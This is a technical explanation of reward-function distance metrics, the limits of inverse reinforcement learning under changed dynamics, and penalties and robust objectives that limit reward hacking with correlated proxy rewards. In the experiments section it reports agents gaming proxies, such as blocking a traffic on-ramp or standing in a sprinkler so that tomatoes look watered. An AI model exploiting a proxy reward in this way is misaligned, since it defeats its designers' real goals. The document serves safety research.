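The proof treats each state and action separately. The rewards for the possible next states are the unknowns in two linear equations, one for the expected reward in training and one for the expected reward in deployment. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

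Even a tiny change in the dynamics can be enough to make an agent choose the wrong action. Suppose action a still leads to x 99.9% of the time in deployment but leads to z 0.1% of the time. With the true reward of −10 for z, the expected reward for a is 0.989, so a remains better than b. A learned reward of −1,999 for z would fit the training environment equally well, but it makes the expected reward for a 0.999 − 1.999 = −1. An agent that optimises the learned reward would switch to b and lose the full difference between the best and worst achievable true reward.

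This matters most for inverse reinforcement learning. The standard models of behaviour assume that the agent always acts optimally, that it chooses better actions with higher probability, or that it maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. In all three, behaviour depends on the rewards only through their expected values under τ, so no number of demonstrations from one environment can distinguish rewards that differ by S'-redistribution.

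Skalse and Abate show that the rewards compatible with any observed policy always include two whose STARC distance from each other under the deployment dynamics is arbitrarily close to 1. By the triangle inequality, at least one of the two must be about 0.5 or more from the true reward. A related theorem shows that if an algorithm is even slightly wrong about the dynamics in which the demonstrator acted, it cannot guarantee that the inferred reward is within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate had presumed that nearly identical dynamics would lead to similar orderings of policies.

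### A slippery grid

In the example with z, deployment introduces a transition that never occurs in training. Skalse and Abate describe a case where every deployment transition also occurs in training, but with a different probability. An agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap around. In training the floor is slippery, so an attempt to move right takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three actions work the same way. In deployment the agent always moves in the direction it selects.

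The following pair of rewards fits their description. Neither reward pays anything for moving straight up or down.

| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |

On the slippery floor, choosing right has an expected reward of 1 under both reward functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Choosing left has an expected reward of −1 under both, and choosing up or down has 0, so the STARC distance is 0. On the dry floor, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left, so the distance is 1.

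EPIC does better here because it does not average over next states. With uniform D_S and D_A and zero rewards for longer jumps, canonicalisation leaves the reward functions unchanged because the rewards for left and right cancel. The EPIC distance is 0.35 over the transitions of a random policy on the slippery floor. EPIC's sensitivity to S'-redistribution is useful if the floor might dry out.

The type of training data matters for the same reason. Someone labeling individual transitions would give different labels under these two rewards, so a model could distinguish the rewards using those labels, but not using demonstrations of which action the agent chose. Neither kind of data includes transitions that never occur in training.

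### How much the impossibility result rules out

The theorem concerns the worst reward that fits the data, and an actual learning algorithm may choose a better one. The example with a 0.1% chance of reaching z also required a reward of −1,999, although the true rewards lie between −10 and 1. Limiting the size of rewards gives a weak guarantee. Suppose all rewards lie between −B and B, the two reward functions have the same expected rewards in training, and the change in dynamics moves at most a fraction ε of the transition probability for any state and action. Their expected rewards in deployment then differ by at most 4Bε, and the regret is at most 8Bε/(1 − γ). With B = 10, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.8. When action a always leads to z, ε is 1 and the bound is 800, which is too large to be useful.

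Another option is to restrict the algorithm to certain reward functions, such as those that depend only on the state and action. This rules out using only S'-redistribution, but Skalse and Abate point out that shaping a reward and then averaging over next states still produces a reward of this kind, and the result depends on the training dynamics.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for taking a in s, wherever it leads, and 0 otherwise. Shaping with a potential of −20 in x, then averaging over the training dynamics, changes the reward for a to 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17. It also adds a reward of 2 for every step in x. These later rewards have a discounted value of 18 from s, so a is still worth 1 in training. In deployment, a leads to z, so the agent never receives the later rewards and a is worth −17. The agent therefore chooses b and misses the true reward of 1.

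Ordinary shaping, in which the reward can depend on the actual next state, avoids this problem because the agent would not receive the −18 when it arrives in z. AIRL restricts the reward further, to depend only on the state, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this reward transfers to the altered maze.

### Changing the discount rate or the start state

Potential shaping depends on the discount rate, so two rewards that are equivalent under one rate may not be equivalent under another. Skalse and Abate proved that such rewards can be almost as far apart as possible under the second rate, however close the two rates are. This holds whenever the agent's action affects the next state somewhere in the environment.

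Their example has three states. From the first, the agent can go directly to the third or visit the second on the way. Suppose the direct route has a reward of 1, the detour has none, and we shape the reward with a potential of 1,000 in the second state and zero elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, entering the second state gives 900 and leaving it gives −1,000, or −900 after discounting, so the detour is still worth 0. If γ falls to 0.89 and the shaped rewards stay the same, the discounted penalty for leaving is only 890, so the detour is worth 10 and the agent takes it. As before, a tiny change has this effect only when the reward is very large.

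Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising because researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and the rate behind an observed policy is often hard to determine. A mismatch between two discount rates also leaves no trace in the environment, whereas a robot's engineers might notice a moved door. Restricting the reward can help here too. If only one transition ever has a non-zero reward, the discount rate does not affect which policies are optimal.

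Changing the start state is less serious because it leaves equivalent rewards equivalent, as Skalse and Abate note. But the same non-zero distance can imply a very different loss after the change. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms, makes one choice there and stops. The true reward is 1 for the good choice and 0 for the bad one. The learned reward is correct in the first room and reversed in the second. VAL with a uniform policy and an L2 norm gives a distance of 0.71, however often episodes start in each room. The worst-case regret, however, is 0.2% of the achievable range if 99.9% of episodes start in the first room, and the whole range if 99.9% start in the second. The theorems hold in both cases, but with different constants.

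### Using the deployment dynamics

Skalse and colleagues do not consider the dependence on τ a meaningful limitation. To evaluate a reward in a new environment, one can compute the STARC distance with that environment's dynamics. VAL only needs samples from τ, so a simulator is enough. In the example with z, using the new dynamics gives the correct distance of 1.

Their reply works when the change is known in advance and someone can evaluate both rewards on the new transitions. For example, an engineer who plans to lock a door can lock it in the simulator first. If there are several candidate environments, one can compute the distance in each and take the maximum. This maximum is still a pseudometric, and it bounds the regret in every candidate when used with the largest of their soundness constants.

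The comparison is less useful when the change is discovered only after deployment. Without a simulator, someone has to take a to learn that it now leads to z, and the comparison was meant to help avoid that action. It also requires the true reward for arriving in z, an outcome people may not have considered before.

Skalse and colleagues also note that the value function in VAL can come from a different environment, perhaps one designed to make the values easy to compute. This removes shaping but not S'-redistribution. A redistribution that leaves every expected reward unchanged in deployment can still change the values computed in another environment, so two equivalent rewards would get different canonical forms. The averages and the value function should therefore use the same dynamics.

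### A distance that does not use the dynamics

If the deployment dynamics are unknown, Skalse and colleagues suggest metrics that do not depend on τ. These metrics canonicalise each reward function by removing only shaping, then normalise the results and measure the distance between them as STARC does. EPIC belongs to this family when D gives every triple a positive probability and samples the state, action and next state independently.

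A result by Skalse and Abate supports removing only shaping here. They proved that two rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories from a given start state the same way if and only if the rewards differ by shaping and positive scaling. Some of these distributions could not be produced by any policy in any ordinary environment, so this condition is slightly stricter than requiring the same ordering of policies under every τ.

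The bound that Skalse and colleagues proved for EPIC holds for every metric in the family, with a single constant U for all τ and all start states:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × L₂(R₁) × d(R₁, R₂), whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁)

Here L₂(R₁) is the L2 size of the true reward. The proof works for every τ because the norm includes every triple. If two standardised rewards differ by at most e on all triples, a policy's returns under them differ by at most e/(1 − γ), whatever the dynamics.

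This guarantee is weaker than soundness because it is relative to the reward's size, as in the coin game. The bound is also loose. Suppose we use EPIC's canonicalisation, normalise by the largest absolute value, and take half the largest difference as the distance. Canonicalisation can increase the largest absolute reward by a factor of at most 2(1 + γ), so the regret is at most 8(1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the largest absolute reward times the distance. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 152. The regret cannot exceed 20 times the largest absolute reward in any environment, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.13.

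This version has no coverage weights, and in the example with z it gives a distance of 1 between the true and learned rewards. But computing it exactly requires evaluating both rewards on every triple, and a maximum taken over a sample can miss the triple where the true maximum occurs.

### Learning from several environments

Combining behaviour learned in several environments can reduce the ambiguity by narrowing the set of rewards that could explain the behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Cao and colleagues that shows this for agents that maximise return plus a bonus for randomness, when rewards depend only on the state and action. Metelli and colleagues later extended the analysis to environments with constraints and to other kinds of bonus.

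When rewards also depend on the next state, additional environments can help determine them. Suppose we ignore shaping and know the expected reward for every state and action in each environment. If action a in state s has four possible next states, there are four unknown rewards, but each environment gives only one equation for them. Determining all four rewards therefore requires four environments whose next-state distributions for a in s are linearly independent.

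We do not always need to determine every reward. If the deployment distribution for action a is a weighted combination of the training distributions, the expected reward in deployment is the same combination of the expected rewards in training. On the slippery grid, adding demonstrations from the dry floor would show which of the two rewards is correct.

In the example with z, a second training environment in which a leads to x or z with equal probability would also help. The true expected reward for a there is (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5, so a competent demonstrator would choose b. Under the learned reward, the expected reward for a is 5.5, so the demonstrator should choose a. Seeing the demonstrator choose b therefore rules out the learned reward. But ten more environments in which a never leads to z would leave the reward for z as unconstrained as before.

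### What survives each kind of change

The table summarises the guarantees for a fixed discount rate. "Yes" means the same distance and constant still bound the regret after the change. K is the coverage coefficient. The entries for EPIC assume that D draws the state, action and next state independently.

| Metric | What it needs | Regret it bounds | New policy | New start state | New dynamics | New coverage |
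|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, D includes every triple | Both rewards on every triple | Loss relative to the reward's L2 size | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; recompute distance and constant |
| EPIC, D omits some triples | Both rewards on the triples that D, D_S and D_A use | Loss relative to the reward's L2 size, if K is finite | Only if K still covers it | Only if K still covers the policies | Only if K still covers the policies | No; recompute distance and K |
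| DARD | Transition model; both rewards, including on some impossible jumps | None proved | – | – | – | – |
| SRRD | Sample of transitions with both rewards | Same as EPIC, but proved only for full coverage | With full coverage | With full coverage | With full coverage | No |
| STARC, exact | τ and both rewards on every possible transition | Worst-case loss relative to the range of returns, from above and below | Yes | Same distance, new constants | No; recompute with the new τ | Recompute; fails if zero weights break the norm |
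| STARC, sampled | Samples from τ, both rewards on them, estimated values | None proved for the estimate | – | – | – | – |

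## Bounding the loss by limiting how far a policy leaves the data

Restricting the policy, like improving coverage, can make a small distance meaningful. This approach accepts a distance measured on limited data and penalizes the policy during training for visiting transitions that are rare in that data. The agent obtains less learned reward, but the restriction provides a guarantee about the true reward.

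### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build such a guarantee around a base policy, such as an imitation of human drivers or a language model before reinforcement learning. They call a reward function an r-correlated proxy if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as the case where a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

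Here the coverage distribution D is the base policy's occupancy measure, normalized to sum to 1, and r is the correlation used to compute the Pearson distance.

Unlike EPIC, the definition does not canonicalise the rewards. The raw arrival and departure rewards in the two-room example are uncorrelated, so neither counts as a proxy for the other even though they are equivalent. One could canonicalise both rewards first and still use the bound below, since shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

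A reward model that fits its data well meets the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error over the base policy's visits is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε.

### Deriving the bound

Take each reward, subtract its mean over D and divide by its standard deviation over D. Call the results T for the true reward and P for the proxy. The average of T over the visits of a policy π, written E_π[T], is the change in true return from the base policy to π, in standard deviations of the true reward. (Returns here carry a factor of 1 − γ, which makes them averages per step.)

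Now split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a residual U:

P = rT + U

U has a mean of zero over D and is uncorrelated with T. Its variance is 1 − r², because P has a variance of 1 and rT has a variance of r². Averaging over π's visits gives

E_π[P] = r × E_π[T] + E_π[U]

The proxy's average is known, so the only obstacle to a statement about T is the average of U. Since U averages zero over D, subtracting D from π's occupancy measure μ changes nothing:

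E_π[U] = Σ (μ − D) × U = Σ [√D × U] × [(μ − D)/√D]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the inner product of two lists is at most the product of their lengths. The first list has length √(1 − r²). The squared length of the second is the χ² divergence between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ (μ − D)²/D

It also equals the average of μ/D over π's visits, minus 1. Therefore

E_π[T] ≥ (1/r) × (E_π[P] − √((1 − r²)χ²))

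This is Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues, including the factor of 1/r. It requires D to be positive everywhere π visits, because χ² is infinite otherwise. When the Pearson distance is small, √(1 − r²) is about twice that distance, so the penalty is roughly twice the distance times √χ².

A weaker correlation lowers the limit on the gain that the bound can guarantee, despite the factor of 1/r. The guaranteed gain is at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, and this second factor is 0.88 for r = 0.992 and 0.27 for r = 0.5.

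The table applies the bound to the three-action example, for an agent that always takes the overrated action b. All gains, penalties and changes are in standard deviations.

| δ | r | χ² | Gain in proxy return | Penalty | Bound on true change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.484 | 9 | 2.06 | 2.62 | −1.157 | −0.905 |
| 0.01 | 0.924 | 99 | 2.86 | 3.79 | −1.010 | −0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.992 | 999 | 2.99 | 3.98 | −1.001 | −0.999 |
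| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 9,999 | 3.00 | 4.00 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

EPIC's regret bound rose from 54.5 to 2,262 over the same range of δ. This one stays close to the truth because √χ² grows at the same rate as the distance shrinks. (Under uniform coverage r is zero, so the learned reward is not a proxy at all.)

The bound also gives a training objective. Dropping the constants leaves the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). At δ = 0.001, λ is 0.063, and the policy that maximises this objective takes action a about 98% of the time and b about 2%, which gives a true return of 0.98 instead of 0.

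### Actions or occupancy, KL or χ²

Developers who train language models on human feedback already use a penalty of this kind, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio instead of the ratio itself, so it penalises rare behaviour much less than χ² does. When δ = 0.001, the agent that always takes b has a KL divergence of 6.9 and a χ² of 999. Making b ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the KL divergence but multiplies χ² by about ten.

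The usual KL penalty also compares action probabilities in each state, not how often the policy reaches each state, and small changes in action probabilities can add up. Suppose the base policy has a 1% chance at each step of permanently leaving a good state for a bad one. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising that chance to 2% cuts the discounted time in the good state by a third. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family of divergences between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true return. For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, penalizing changes in action probabilities is equivalent to penalizing changes in how often the policy reaches each state. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

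They tested the penalties in five tasks with known reward hacks:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commute times. An agent trained on the proxy blocks the on-ramp so that cars on the highway can move fast.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose control, the proxy emphasises the price of insulin over the patient's health.
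- In a small grid world, a robot should water tomatoes but gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.
- In the language task, a small reward model is the proxy for a much larger one.

In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone lowered the true return below the base policy's. The table shows median true returns over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

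| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The χ² penalty on occupancy did better than the KL penalty on actions in every task, though only slightly in traffic and language. In the language task, its main advantage was consistency across runs. Another language model compared the responses with the base policy's. All five χ² runs won 52% to 54% of these comparisons, while one KL run won only 12%.

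These results probably overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because the researchers chose each coefficient using the true reward, which is unavailable when the method is needed. The results can be sensitive to that choice. In traffic, halving the best χ² coefficient left the median at −1.35 but raised the standard deviation across runs from 0.06 to 30, and halving it again gave a median of −54. The results also depend on how occupancy is measured. The figures above count states and actions together. With states alone, the χ² penalty in traffic scored −2.18, barely better than the base policy.

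### Training against the worst correlated reward

The penalty above comes from an inequality that discards some information. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) recover that information by finding the worst true reward for a given policy, among all those with the stated correlation, and training the policy to do as well as possible under that reward.

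Their answer also follows from splitting the rewards the other way round, as T = rP + W. Since W is uncorrelated with P, the part of the policy's departure from D that lies along P cannot affect W's average. That part accounts for (E_π[P])² of the χ² divergence, so one can subtract it:

E_π[T] ≥ r × E_π[P] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (E_π[P])²)

In the three-action example at δ = 0.001, this gives −0.999, which equals the actual change. With three actions, only two standardised rewards have the required correlation with the proxy, and the true reward is the worse of the two for action b.

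Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, the algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues used for occupancy penalties, in the same five tasks. The new method produced policies with better worst-case returns and competitive true returns. The first result is unsurprising because the method maximises worst-case return. In a more independent test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 reward functions at random for each of several values of r, in traffic and pandemic control. The new method had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of r.

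A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. The worst-case weights then show which features a policy neglects. This variant did best when the assumption held and did worse when the true reward included features absent from training.

Neither method solves the problem of finding r. Liu and colleagues chose r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.9 for glucose by training policies with several values and keeping the value whose policy had the best worst-case return. They therefore tuned r rather than measuring it, and they acknowledge that when r is unknown, it is unclear which worst case is meaningful. Measuring r requires the true reward on a sample from the base policy, and that sample has the same gaps as D. If a sample from the three-action example omits b, the estimated r is 1 and λ is zero, so the agent is free to take b.

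### Estimating the divergence

Rare visits dominate the χ² divergence, which makes it both useful and hard to estimate. Both groups train a discriminator, as AIRL does, but theirs distinguishes the current policy's visits from the base policy's. At its optimum, the network outputs the logarithm of μ/D. Exponentiating this output gives the ratio needed for the penalty, but also magnifies any error in the output.

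To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty on each step and discard the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate χ². Suppose a policy takes some action 1% of the time and the base policy takes it once in 100,000 times. The true χ² is about 10, almost all of it from that action. The trimmed estimate is near zero, so using it in the bound would give a false guarantee.

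Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never visits, and traced this to too few training updates for the discriminator. More updates reduced such visits considerably. In pandemic and glucose control they detected none for any policy, but they caution that the discriminator may have missed them. They excluded trajectories with such visits from the worst-case scores and reported the frequency of the visits separately, so the scores omit the behaviour to which the guarantee does not apply. Their error bound for the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

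### Coverage coefficients for human feedback

Theories of learning from human feedback use the same divergence to describe how a reward model's error grows as the language model changes. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, define the χ² coverage coefficient as

C = √(1 + χ²)

where χ² compares the prompts and responses that the trained model meets and produces with those in the reward model's training data. They prove that a policy's return under the learned reward differs from its true return by at most C times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the training data.

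In the three-action example at δ = 0.001, the policy that always takes b has C = √1000 = 31.6, and the root-mean-square error is 0.063. Their product is 2, exactly the amount by which the learned reward overrates b. The optimal policy has C = 1.41, so its error is at most 0.09. Adding 2 and 0.09 gives an upper bound of 2.09 on the regret. This bound is far below the 713 from EPIC's theorem but still uninformative, since regret cannot exceed 1.

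The theorem assumes that the trained model never produces a response with probability zero under the training distribution, and that χ² is finite. Language models give every response some probability, so the first condition is easy to meet, but C can still be very large. Suppose a trained model always gives the same 500-token response, and the original model gives each of those tokens probability 0.9. The original model then produces the whole response with probability 0.9⁵⁰⁰, so C is about 3 × 10¹¹.

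Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in the policy. If a type of prompt makes up 0.1% of the labelled data but 10% of deployment, the first factor is 3.3 even if the language model has not changed. A penalty for leaving the original model cannot reduce that factor. Their bound has another term for a common shortcut, capping the log-ratio in the KL penalty. With a cap of 5, training penalizes action b as if the policy had made it 148 times more common, when the true figure is 1,000. More data does not remove this mismatch. The root-mean-square error is not directly observable either, because people usually compare responses instead of scoring them.

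The results above concern how well existing data cover the policy that training produces. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how well a candidate policy covers the optimal one, because data collected with a candidate that covers it well can reveal what the optimal policy does. The coverage coefficient is the optimal policy's probability of a response divided by the candidate's, averaged over the optimal policy's responses.

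They prove that, with a KL penalty of strength β, this coefficient is at most

1 + κ × (the candidate's shortfall in penalised return)/β

where κ grows roughly like e^(2R/β) and R is the largest possible reward. A candidate with nearly optimal penalised return must therefore cover the optimal policy well. Without the penalty this fails. If one action pays slightly more than another, a policy that always takes the second is nearly optimal but never tries the first, so the coefficient is infinite.

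The size of κ limits how useful the result is in practice. With R = 1, β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.01, the coefficient is at most 1.09. If β is 0.1 instead, the upper bound rises to about 49 million.

Imperfect reward models have a safer role in this analysis. Huang and colleagues train a policy on each one and use the most promising policy to collect new human comparisons, from which the final policy learns. A bad reward model then wastes some labels, but the final policy is not trained to maximise it. In their practical version, the most promising policy is the one that most often beats the current policy in pairwise comparisons. They tested this version on summarisation, with a reward model in place of human judges, and found it effective.

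### Stopping before the true return can fall

An agent can also stay closer to its starting behaviour by training for less time. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their STARC metric, the angle between two rewards. Suppose the true reward is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy. If a training step moves the occupancy measure in a direction within 90° − θ of the proxy, it cannot lower the return under any reward within θ of the proxy. If the direction is further from the proxy than that, the step lowers the return under at least one of these rewards.

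The slope of a training step is its gain in proxy return divided by the distance that the occupancy measure moves. Under the rule, training stops when this slope falls below sin θ times the proxy's size, counting only the part of the proxy that affects the ordering of policies. (The paper's theorem and corollary agree with this version, but the inequality in its pseudocode seems to be reversed.) Under steepest ascent, the slope falls each time the path meets a face of the polytope and turns, so once it is below the threshold, no later step is safe. Among the policies along the path, the rule picks the one with the best worst-case true return.

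In the three-action example, if training starts from the uniform policy, the true return is initially 1/3. Steepest ascent first shifts probability from c to b, which leaves the true return unchanged, and then from a to b, which reduces it to zero. The second step is at 60° to the proxy, so it is safe only if θ is at most 30°. With θ set to 90°, the actual angle between the two rewards, the rule stops training before any harm. But inferring the angle from the correlation of 0.992 on the data would give a θ of about 7°, and training would continue until the agent always took b. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if θ is set too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

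They tested the rule on randomly generated environments and rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs without the rule, and in none with it. However, using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, and about four fifths of the runs had no fall to prevent. Less reward was lost when θ was small.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective for choosing among all policies, not only those along one training path. It closely resembles Liu and colleagues' objective. Both take the part of the occupancy measure that lies along the proxy and subtract tan θ times the part at right angles to it. In Liu and colleagues' version, r is the cosine of θ, and occupancy is relative to the base policy. Their objective weights transitions by how often the base policy visits them, which makes the angle measurable from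 data but makes the penalty for rare transitions enormous. Karwowski and colleagues weight all transitions equally, which avoids this problem, but finding the angle then requires the true reward everywhere.

### Good policies that the penalty rules out

A penalty strict enough to exclude every harmful policy also excludes some good ones. In one of the counterexamples by Laidlaw and colleagues, with r = 0.5, an agent makes a single choice. Two thirds of the time it starts in a state with a good action (true reward 1, proxy reward 1) and a bad one (true reward −1, proxy reward 0). Otherwise it starts in a state where both actions have a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1. The base policy picks the good action half the time.

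Always picking the good action is optimal under both rewards and raises the true return by 0.82 standard deviations. The bound allows for a loss of 0.60, and the tighter one by Liu and colleagues for a loss of 0.41. No policy makes either bound positive, so an agent trained on either objective keeps the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that such cases exist for every r between 0 and 1, and rely on experiments to argue that improvement is often possible. Training with the χ² penalty on occupancy achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in glucose control, and about 11% in pandemic control.

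The bound also compares the new policy with the base policy, not with the best one. To bound regret, one must know how far the base policy is from optimal and add that shortfall to the bound. If the base policy never takes some action, χ² is infinite for every policy that does, so the agent has to avoid that action even if it is the best one available.
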